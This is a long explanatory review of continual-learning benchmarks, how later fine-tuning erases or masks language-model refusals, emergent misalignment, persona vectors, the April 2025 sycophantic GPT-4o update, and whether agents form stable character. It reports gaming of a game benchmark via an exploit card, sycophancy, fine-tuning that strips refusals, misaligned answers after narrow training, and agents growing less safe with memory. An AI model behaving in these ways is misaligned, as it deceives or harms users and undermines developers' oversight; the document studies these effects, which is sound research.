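Snorkel AI's page still lists only the original 12 systems for this benchmark, although it has scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. The best evidence on newer models comes from a board game and a set of data-analysis problems.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a fairly obscure game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. A model plays ten times, taking notes, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. The researchers measure learning by subtracting the model's score on a separate run of only two attempts. In July 2026, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

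A high score in this game doesn't prove that an agent has learned. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped partly because it exploited a card that bypasses much of the strategy, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. Epoch AI declined to make the agents tidy their notes, arguing that doing so unprompted is part of the ability being tested.

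Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of three to five related data-analysis problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation, and another started fresh on each problem. After a quarter of the time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the end, their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. Claude Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower with experience than without it.

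Much of the early lead probably came from a faster start. Experience let Kimi K3 submit its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner, and an agent's score counts as zero until it submits one. Most comparisons were also run only once. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain averaged over the time limit varied by up to 7.1 points, which is more than the 6.1-point gain in the main result for that agent.

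### When the facts change

An agent with a perfect memory can still be wrong if the world has changed. The database task in Continual Learning Bench tests this by adding a column of updated prices to the electronics table after question 20 while keeping the old column. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier gets a plausible but outdated answer. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

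*MetaClaw* (2026) tests whether an agent can follow workplace rules that change through user feedback. It covers a longer period, with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays.

In personal assistants, the changing facts are about the user. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented people. Over three months, each person has nearly 2,000 conversations, and the facts the assistant should know change about 1,170 times. More than a third of those changes correct or delete something. A typical three-month question depends on 28 earlier conversations, whereas 94% of questions in LoCoMo, an older memory benchmark, depend on two or fewer.

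Memora's score penalises outdated facts:

score = share of current facts included − λ × share of outdated facts used

λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked for that question, and the score can't go below zero. If a user has moved house, for example, the answer should give the new address and leave out the old one. An answer that gives both addresses scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a test that checked only for the new address would give it full marks.

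Uddin and colleagues tested four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and six memory systems. The models often reused outdated facts, and the memory systems helped only a little. But all six systems wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, so they might do better with a newer one.

### Questions to ask about a claim

A claim that a system learns continually is only as good as the test behind it. These questions cover the most common problems:

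- Did the researchers try more than one task order? On one real robot, the final score more than halved when a different task came first. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges its tasks from easy to hard, so a falling score there doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is getting worse.
- How many seeds did they use? A seed sets the random choices in a run, and one unlucky run can decide a comparison, as may have happened when replay beat joint training on a real robot arm.
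- Could the system know the material from pretraining, as some robot policies may have known LIBERO? Continual Learning Bench takes its bugs from two public software projects, so models may have seen the fixes before.
- Did every method get the same amount of computing? Replay, for example, needs extra training steps to cover the same new data.
- How much old data could each method use? FOREVER, for instance, did better when it could store more old examples.
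- How did the researchers choose the settings? A learning rate picked after testing on the whole sequence relies on tasks that a deployed system wouldn't have met yet. Competing methods also need equally careful tuning, since gentler settings removed much of the forgetting once blamed on supervised fine-tuning. Even the length at which software summarises a conversation matters. In Epoch AI's game, a lower limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and cut Claude Fable 5's by 11.9.
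- How long was the sequence? *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives an agent just two basic tasks to learn from before each advanced one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) points out that most reported gains from optimising agents come from a single round, which doesn't show whether they survive the next.
- Did they test unrelated skills and safety? In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), lessons from one kind of code repair made an agent worse at others. Over 27 sequences in random order, an agent that applied all its lessons everywhere did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. Keeping each lesson to its own kind of task fixed this. Safety needs separate tests, because an agent can get better at its work while becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests.

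### Conditions that benchmarks leave out

No current benchmark appears to follow a system through months of real use while its weights keep changing. Continual Learning Bench has at most 120 items in a sequence, and its first results don't include any method that updates weights. SCLATE covers days to weeks of simulated time. The monthly web-page experiment updated a model's weights with more than ten years of text, but nobody was using the model at the time.

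Robot benchmarks leave out much of what happens in a home. Over a year, a gripper wears down, the furniture moves, a child leaves toys on the floor, and the owner asks for chores nobody planned for. The tests on real robot arms used fixed lists of tasks, and staff reset the scene.

Benchmarks also usually treat feedback as honest and consistent. In a public service, users want different things from the same model, and some try to corrupt it. A user may also ask the company to delete their data after the model has learned from it. A realistic test would combine these problems and repeat safety checks after every update, including checks for behaviour that no one meant to change.

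## How later training changes a language model's behaviour

Training gives a language model tendencies as well as skills. A chat model typically refuses to help with a burglary, says when it is unsure and keeps to a certain tone. Later training can erase a tendency, so that the model would have to learn it again from scratch, or mask it, so that the behaviour stops but returns after a few examples or a change to the prompt. Later training on one narrow kind of example can also create a new tendency that changes the model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover.

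### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the share of answers with the worst harm rating from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B. Mixing 250 safety examples into the data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better.

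Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, using only 100 examples in some runs. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled and its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Llama: harmful requests | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful requests | Qwen: MMLU |
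|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals much more than knowledge, and LoRA delayed the damage but did not always prevent it. The training was harsh, though. Llama's MMLU score of 28% is close to guessing, and the learning rate for full fine-tuning was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. A lower rate might have preserved more of the models' refusals and knowledge. These results also do not show how today's largest models would behave.

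Extra safety training gave little protection against later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 more refusals and another on 10,000, until neither fulfilled any harmful request in the test. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, the first copy fulfilled 85.7% of the harmful requests and the second 59.6%.

### Masked rather than erased

Guo and colleagues' recovery tests suggest that most of this loss was masking. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and after the 5,000-example training, 50 were enough. Even without more training, making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other copy.

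In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the original model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but this result is less informative than it looks because the last layer's state determines the next word almost directly.

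A score of 0% also has a limitation: a model that refused everything would get it too.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) attributes it to conflicting gradients, since training on the new task often pushes the weights in a direction that weakens safety. It proposes keeping updates perpendicular to the safety directions, much as orthogonal gradient descent does to protect old skills. Guo and colleagues tested the conflict explanation by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. In the model copy with 256 extra refusals, harmful answers rose to 54.2% with these examples, compared with 83.0% with random ones. Conflict therefore made the damage worse, but substantial damage occurred even when there was little conflict.

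### Protecting refusals over several tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in sequence. Without measures to preserve safety, both models fulfilled more harmful requests after this training, and the size of the increase depended largely on which task came last.

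The researchers then added 500 replay examples to each task: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that resembled attacks. One method trained the model on written refusals of the harmful requests and helpful answers to the harmless ones. The other trained it to match the original model's raw scores for each token, as in dark experience replay.

In Mistral, replay with written answers cut harmful compliance to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's level, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53.4 points. Matching the original scores changed the two figures by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Replay with written answers replaced the old disposition with a much more cautious one, while score matching mostly preserved it, including any faults it had. Task scores hardly showed the difference, so a developer who tested only the three tasks would have missed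 it.

A developer can also prepare a model for later training by someone else. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* changes the reinforcement learning that teaches the behaviour in the first place. Instead of the average reward, it maximises

−λ log(average of e^(−r/λ))

where r is the reward for an answer and a small λ gives bad answers more weight. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 four times out of five and otherwise 0. Both average 0.8. With λ at 0.2, the first still scores 0.8 but the second only 0.32. The formula comes from asking how low the average reward could fall if later training moved the policy a limited distance, measured by KL divergence.

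Models trained with the new objective kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on instructions or mathematics. The objective also protected mathematical skill. Two versions of a mathematics model each solved 73% of a set of problems before further training on code. Afterwards, the version trained with the new objective solved 64.5%, and the version trained with ordinary GRPO solved 42.3%.

### Emergent misalignment

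In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

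Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, but fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not, so the cause was the content of the answers rather than fine-tuning itself. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded bad answers. Because a reward is only a number, the model could not have picked up malice from the wording of example answers. Cheating on real programming tasks made a model more deceptive but did not produce misalignment on the 44 questions.

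*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) into features that people can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, one controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

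One explanation of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on wrong answers makes a model behave badly more widely, is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. The narrow training strengthens a villain character because this makes all the wrong answers more likely at once, and the villain's other habits become stronger too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found persona features of this kind in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination. The effect varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards.

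Misalignment of this kind is easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but some of the habit of writing insecure code survived, as that model was still more likely to do so than the one retrained on secure code.

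Older traits may also survive after a model learns a new one. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama's score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Researchers then added an "honesty direction", computed from the original model, to the fine-tuned model's activations. The score rose to 79.4%, so the model could still use that direction. But this is well above the original score, so the intervention did more than restore the model's earlier honesty. Even with the intervention, 24.2% of answers in the misalignment test were still bad.

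### Persona vectors

The honesty direction is an example of a more general method. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait from a model's activations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of the trait in words. For flattery, the model answers questions under instructions to flatter the user, and again under instructions not to. The vector is

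v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two. If the averages were (5, 2) with flattery and (1, 2) without it, v would be (4, 0), so only the first number would track flattery.

A developer can use v to check training data in advance, by comparing the dataset's answers with the ones the model would give itself:

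predicted shift = average of (activations for dataset answer − activations for own answer) · v / ‖v‖

If the dataset's answers averaged (3, 6) and the model's own averaged (1, 2), the predicted shift towards flattery would be 2, the difference between the first numbers. The second numbers differ more, but they are unrelated to flattery. A large predicted shift can indicate a problem even when no single example looks flattering.

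The developer can then remove the worst examples, or train on all the data and subtract some of v from the activations whenever the model is in use. The developer can also add v during training and remove it afterwards. If the added vector already produces the flattery found in the data, training needs to change the weights less to fit it.

One vector may not capture a whole trait. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed a refusal vector from harmful and harmless requests. After Llama had been trained on written refusals, removing this vector left most of its refusals intact. Developers who monitor such vectors therefore still have to test the model's behaviour.

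### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a trait changing in a released model is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

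An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, frankness wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for half, flattery wins by 0.75 to 0.65. (OpenAI did not publish the real weights.)

OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results. Those results were a poor safeguard, since the new reward had trained the model on much the same kind of approval.

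The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI went back to the old weights, the episode doesn't show whether the update had erased the model's earlier balance or only masked it. OpenAI now says that personality problems can block a release, as other safety problems do.

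### Training a character on purpose

Developers also deliberately train particular traits into models, which they call character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method for this and tested it on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They trained 11 versions of each model, each with a different character, such as sarcastic, loving or secretly malicious.

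1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model answers prompts in that character, the small model answers them normally, and training makes the first kind of answer more likely than the second.
3. The small model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself in character, then trains on them.

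One study tested how deeply training had changed models trained to take on a character by telling them to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves. A separate program then tried to identify the character from each answer. On average, it succeeded more often with the trained models than with models that were only instructed to play the character or had a trait vector added to their activations.

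In a harder test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual style and the trained model had to continue. The identification score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B after all three steps and 0.79 without the self-written material. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 0.86 and 0.66.

These characters are stable under pressure from a prompt, but the tests didn't include further training on other material. Such training weakened refusals in the earlier experiments, and it might weaken a loving or sarcastic character just as easily.

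### Drift towards earlier behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is inherently fragile. In their theory, which treats a model as a program for compressing data, a small amount of new training disturbs what the model learned from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to springs, with pretraining as the stiffer one. However, the proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas safety training normally comes after pretraining.

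They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were the safest at first but the least safe after training on the unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues' results with harmless data don't consistently follow this pattern. Llama with 10,000 extra refusals ended up safer than Llama with none, while Qwen with 10,000 ended up slightly less safe than Qwen with none.

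The effect of model size also seems to depend on the new data. Larger models lost their safe behaviour faster at first in Ji and colleagues' tests, but lost less in the robust policy optimization tests with school mathematics. Larger models may learn faster from unsafe examples but sustain less accidental damage from harmless ones.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the drift to training examples whose target answers are far from what the safety-trained model would say. These examples produce large gradients, so a developer could look for them before training without knowing which disposition they would damage.

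## Whether stable character could form from experience

A developer who trains a model to be sarcastic gives every copy the same trait. For character to come from experience, identical copies would have to become different and stay different across situations and over time. For example, one household robot might become cautious and another bold, and they would still differ months later in a kitchen new to both.

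Chance can produce something similar. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two identical copies can behave differently on any given day. Biologists separate lasting differences from such noise by testing each individual several times and calculating its repeatability:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

If the robots' average caution scores have a variance of 4, and each robot's scores vary around its own average with a variance of 1, repeatability is 0.8. If the differences between robots are only noise, repeatability is close to zero. A full test would also need to put the robots in new situations and compare them with a control group of copies that do the same work without learning from it.

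### People and identical mice

Psychologists usually measure how stable personality is in people using rank-order stability, the correlation between people's relative positions on a trait at two times. Over ten years it is typically about 0.4 to 0.6. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combines studies of more than 178,000 people, found that this stability rises through early life but increases little after age 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found that it falls after about age 50, partly because people's health changes. The fall was clearer in the Australian data than in the German data.

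People with stable traits can still change. Emotional stability tends to increase with age, and if it increased equally in everyone, people would still rank in the same order on it.

People also differ from birth, so these studies can't show whether experience alone would make identical individuals diverge. Inbred mice provide a better test. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 study in which 40 genetically identical mice lived together for three months in a large enclosure full of things to explore. Antennas tracked how evenly each mouse spread its time across the enclosure. Some mice kept to a few spots while others roamed everywhere, and the variance between mice on this measure grew 22-fold.

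That figure exaggerates the divergence because the researchers added up each mouse's scores over four periods. Even if each mouse's score had stayed the same from period to period, the variance of the totals would have been 16 times that of a single period's scores.

A follow-up that scored each period separately still found divergence. In *Early-life environmental enrichment generates persistent individualized behavior in mice*, Zocher, Schilling and colleagues (2020) kept 40 identical mice in 35 connected cages for six months. Repeatability was indistinguishable from zero in the first six weeks, although technical problems left only nine usable nights from those weeks. Repeatability then rose until the fourth month and levelled off.

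Another 40 mice spent three months in such cages and then three months in ordinary ones. Differences in their interest in new objects persisted, with a correlation of 0.59 between tests at the end of each period. For the distance they walked, the correlation was only 0.17, which could be chance. Some of the differences that developed in the first environment therefore lasted in the second, but others didn't.

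Living in a rich environment makes mice differ more from one another in some traits but not others. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in a large enclosure with 40 in standard cages. The enclosure increased the variation in exploration and in the number of new brain cells that survived, but not in body weight or blood sugar. Other groups of enriched mice have also diverged, including the 38 in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, genetically identical mice sharing a different kind of habitat each developed distinct and consistent habits.

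Feedback is a likely cause. A mouse that happens to explore slightly more has more experiences, which may change its brain and lead it to explore even more. In human adults, such feedback seems mostly to maintain differences. Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, followed Swedish twins and found that choosing surroundings that suited their traits generally preserved the differences within pairs rather than increasing them.

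### A model of habit

A small model illustrates how feedback could produce lasting differences between identical machines. It doesn't describe any real agent.

Suppose a robot often has to choose between asking its owner before it puts something away (A) and putting it away without asking (B). Both work equally well. The robot chooses A with probability p, which starts at 0.5, and each choice makes the same choice more likely next time:

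p ← p + s × (c − p)

Here c is 1 if the robot chose A and 0 if it chose B, and s is the size of the step.

If all past choices count equally, s is 1/(n + 3) after n choices. This is a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball of each kind. After each random draw, the ball goes back with another of the same kind. The first choice moves p to 0.67 or 0.33, but after 100 choices, the next one moves it by less than 0.01. Each copy of the robot settles at its own value of p, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The correlation between p after n choices and its final value is √(n/(n + 2)), which is 0.58 after one choice, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after 100.

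If s stays at 0.1, each choice replaces a tenth of the influence of earlier choices, and p drifts until it is so close to 0 or 1 that the robot never changes its behaviour again. About half of the copies end up always asking, and the rest end up never asking. This resembles the entropy collapse that can stall reinforcement learning in language models.

Making 10% of the robot's choices random prevents this. But it also pulls p back towards 0.5, so differences between copies fade.

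| Rule | Where p goes | Eventual spread among copies (standard deviation) | How long a difference lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past choices count equally | Settles at any value | 0.29 | Permanently |
| Each choice replaces 10% of the past | Locks near 0 or 1 | 0.50 | Permanently |
| Same, with 10% random choices | Keeps moving | 0.30 | Half is gone after about 69 choices, on average |

The spread is almost the same in the first and last rows, so a single test of all the copies couldn't distinguish a lasting character from a passing phase. (Random choices would also wear away the differences in the first row, but very slowly. To halve them, the total number of choices would have to grow about a thousandfold.)

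How a learner forgets therefore affects what character it can have. Training at a constant learning rate resembles the second rule, because new examples keep replacing a share of the old. Replay is closer to the first rule if every past example is equally likely to be kept in the buffer. A network that has lost plasticity might also keep its habits, but only because it can no longer learn new ones.

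The model covers one habit in one situation and assumes both choices work equally well. If asking first worked better and the robot learned from the results, most copies would end up asking. Experience is therefore more likely to produce individual character in matters of style, where several ways of acting are equally good, than in skills with one best method.

### Language-model agents that grow apart

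In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on a grid. All ten ran on the same Llama 2 model and started without a personality or memories. At each step, an agent sent a message to any others nearby, rewrote a short summary of its situation and chose a move. The researchers gave the agents a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine agents had the same type and the tenth had another. After 100 steps, the group had five types.

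This is weak evidence of character. The tenth agent had a different type before it had experienced anything, when the agents differed only in name and position, so trivial details in the prompt can change the questionnaire's result. Most of the starting scores were also near the middle of their scales, where a few changed answers can produce a different type. The researchers didn't repeat the questionnaire later or in a new setting to see whether the new types lasted.

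*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) also objects that the agents in studies like this one have no setting for how strongly past behaviour carries over, so researchers can't change or remove that influence to find out what causes the divergence.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's memory matters in a larger experiment, reported in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a simulated society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. Each agent had a fixed written persona and a memory that it wrote itself. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then exchanged memories or personas between this agent and 20 of the others. On a set of personality tests, either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor, and memory had a slightly larger effect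 than persona. When they restarted the society after swapping memory and conversation history, the recipient behaved like the donor from its next turn.

So accumulated notes can change an agent's behaviour as much as its original instructions do. But the authoritarian agent wrote its notes in keeping with its persona, so moving them also moved some of the persona. All 20 swaps also used notes from that one extreme agent.

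Some pairs of agents became regular contacts repeatedly across the ten runs. The number of pairs that did so in at least four runs was 1.9 times what chance and the agents' general sociability would predict. This suggests that an agent's starting persona influenced which relationships it formed, even though its history differed in each run. Alisch and colleagues could establish the pattern only for their main combination of model and personas.

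### Memory and consistency

An agent with a long memory may still behave inconsistently. *Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated older people and health workers, each with preset scores for five personality traits. The study put six of these characters through ten situations, such as loneliness or a family argument, five times each. It then added a memory, then a written structure linking the character's history to its beliefs and reactions, and finally LoRA fine-tuning on data about older people in China.

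| Version | Internal consistency | Agreement between repeated tests | Characters told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality in the prompt only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| Memory added | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| Belief structure added | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning added | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

Internal consistency was measured with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when all the measurements of a trait agree. Memory did not change alpha significantly, but the belief structure raised it sharply. If the ten situations were the separate measurements, an alpha of 0.70 would correspond to an average correlation between situations of only about 0.19, and an alpha of 0.89 to about 0.45. Wang and colleagues suggest that a character needs stable rules for interpreting events as well as memories of them.

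However, the designers supplied both the traits and those rules, so the experiment shows how to keep a given character steady but does not test whether one could form. The gain from fine-tuning is also uncertain, because the fine-tuned model was smaller than the model used for the other versions.

*MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) gives a fixed model an invented past. The program expands a short description, such as a 35-year-old scientist in New York, into a life history with milestones, summaries of each period and detailed scenes from recent years. During a conversation, the model retrieves the memories that fit the situation. With GPT-5.4 Mini, this method scored 4.61 out of 5 on a role-play test, compared with 4.35 for the best of five methods that used written profiles. With a Gemini model, the lead was smaller, 4.71 to 4.62.

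Detailed scenes helped the model most in choosing and explaining its actions, while summaries of whole periods of life were especially important for staying in character. An agent that kept only logs of single events might therefore lack the memories that most help it behave consistently.

But this method invents the experience to fit the character. The program chooses milestones that lead to the person in the description, and the memory doesn't change during use. The invented past also made the model less restrained when provoked. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the method scored 4.52 for avoiding toxic replies, the lowest of the six methods, while a plain profile scored 4.97.

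### When conduct gets worse with experience

Some agents change lastingly as their memories grow, but for the worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents became less safe as they built up records of past successes and failures. In a simulated service job lasting 100 rounds, one agent's safety was stable at first but collapsed at round 60, so a 50-round test would have missed the change.

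When an agent's behavior gets worse over time, its memory isn't necessarily the cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an email agent that broke more safety rules as time went on. An agent without memory did the same when it handled the same emails, so a change in the emails was the cause.

Memory can also lead an agent to apply a user's preference to tasks where it isn't relevant. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that if an agent's notes describe a user as fast or tolerant of risk, the agent may change safety settings in an unrelated task, such as whether an action needs approval. A disposition counts as character partly because it is consistent across situations, but carrying this preference into unrelated tasks is a fault.

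Forgetting can also change how an agent behaves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that when software summarises a long conversation to help with the current task, the summary can leave out safety rules, because a rule may never come up until the agent breaks it. The agent may behave differently from then on, even though it has learned nothing new.

### Robot pets

Companies already market robots as having personalities that grow. Sony says that its robot dog aibo develops its own character as it lives with its owner. Casio makes a similar claim for Moflin, a small furry robot, and advertises more than 4 million possible personalities. Many of these could seem alike. For example, four traits with 45 levels each would give 4.1 million combinations, but most people couldn't tell two neighbouring levels apart.

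No published independent test appears to have followed identical units of either product and measured whether they diverged. Owners' impressions aren't enough, because people readily see personality in pets and machines. A fair test could place 20 new robots in 20 homes for three months, then swap the robots between homes and film how each responds to the same strangers. If a robot's behaviour soon changed to match its new home, it would be adapting to its owner. If it still behaved differently from the others after the swap, as some mice did after changing cages, there would be a much stronger case that it had a lasting personality.

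### Is it only role-play?

An agent that behaves cautiously because its notes describe a cautious past may only be following a script. The memory swaps support this view, since the apparent character moved with the text. But people also rely on memories to know who they are, and behavioural character is defined here by what an agent does, regardless of where the cause is stored.

Where a character is stored still matters in practice. If it is stored in notes, anyone who can edit or copy them can change or duplicate the character, and it may disappear when the software retrieves the wrong notes. Dispositions stored in the weights don't depend on retrieval, but later training can weaken or mask them, as it does with refusals.

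Another reason for doubt is that, in Tang and Guo's tests, role-play quality depended much more on the model playing the character than on the model that wrote its memories. The tests measured how well the model played the characters, so they don't show that the characters themselves were alike. A better test would be to keep an agent's memory, replace its model with a newer one and check whether the agent still differs from others in the same ways. An assistant that someone uses for years will have its model replaced repeatedly.

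Shared training is a more direct threat to individuality. If a fleet of robots pools its experience and receives the same new weights every few minutes, no robot can keep a habit of its own in those weights. Each could still keep its own habits in a small set of private weights or notes. A shared update could then make all the robots more careful while the boldest remained the boldest, much as people's traits can shift with age without changing how people rank relative to one another.

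### The cost of stability

A stable character can preserve bad habits as well as good ones. Suppose the robot in the model has made 100 choices and now puts things away without asking 90% of the time. If every choice and every correction counts equally, its owner would have to correct it about 80 times to bring this down to 50%. After 1,000 choices, it would take about 800 corrections. If each new choice instead replaced a tenth of the past, six corrections would be enough, but six bad experiences could also undo a good habit.

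People face a similar compromise, and their traits never become completely fixed. A developer can also fix some dispositions and let others change. For example, a robot could learn from experience how talkative to be or which games to suggest, while its safety limits and privacy rules stay fixed. Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety constraint that works when an agent is first released may become brittle once the agent has rewritten enough of its memory. Developers would therefore need to repeat the safety tests on agents that have been working for months, with their accumulated memories in place.
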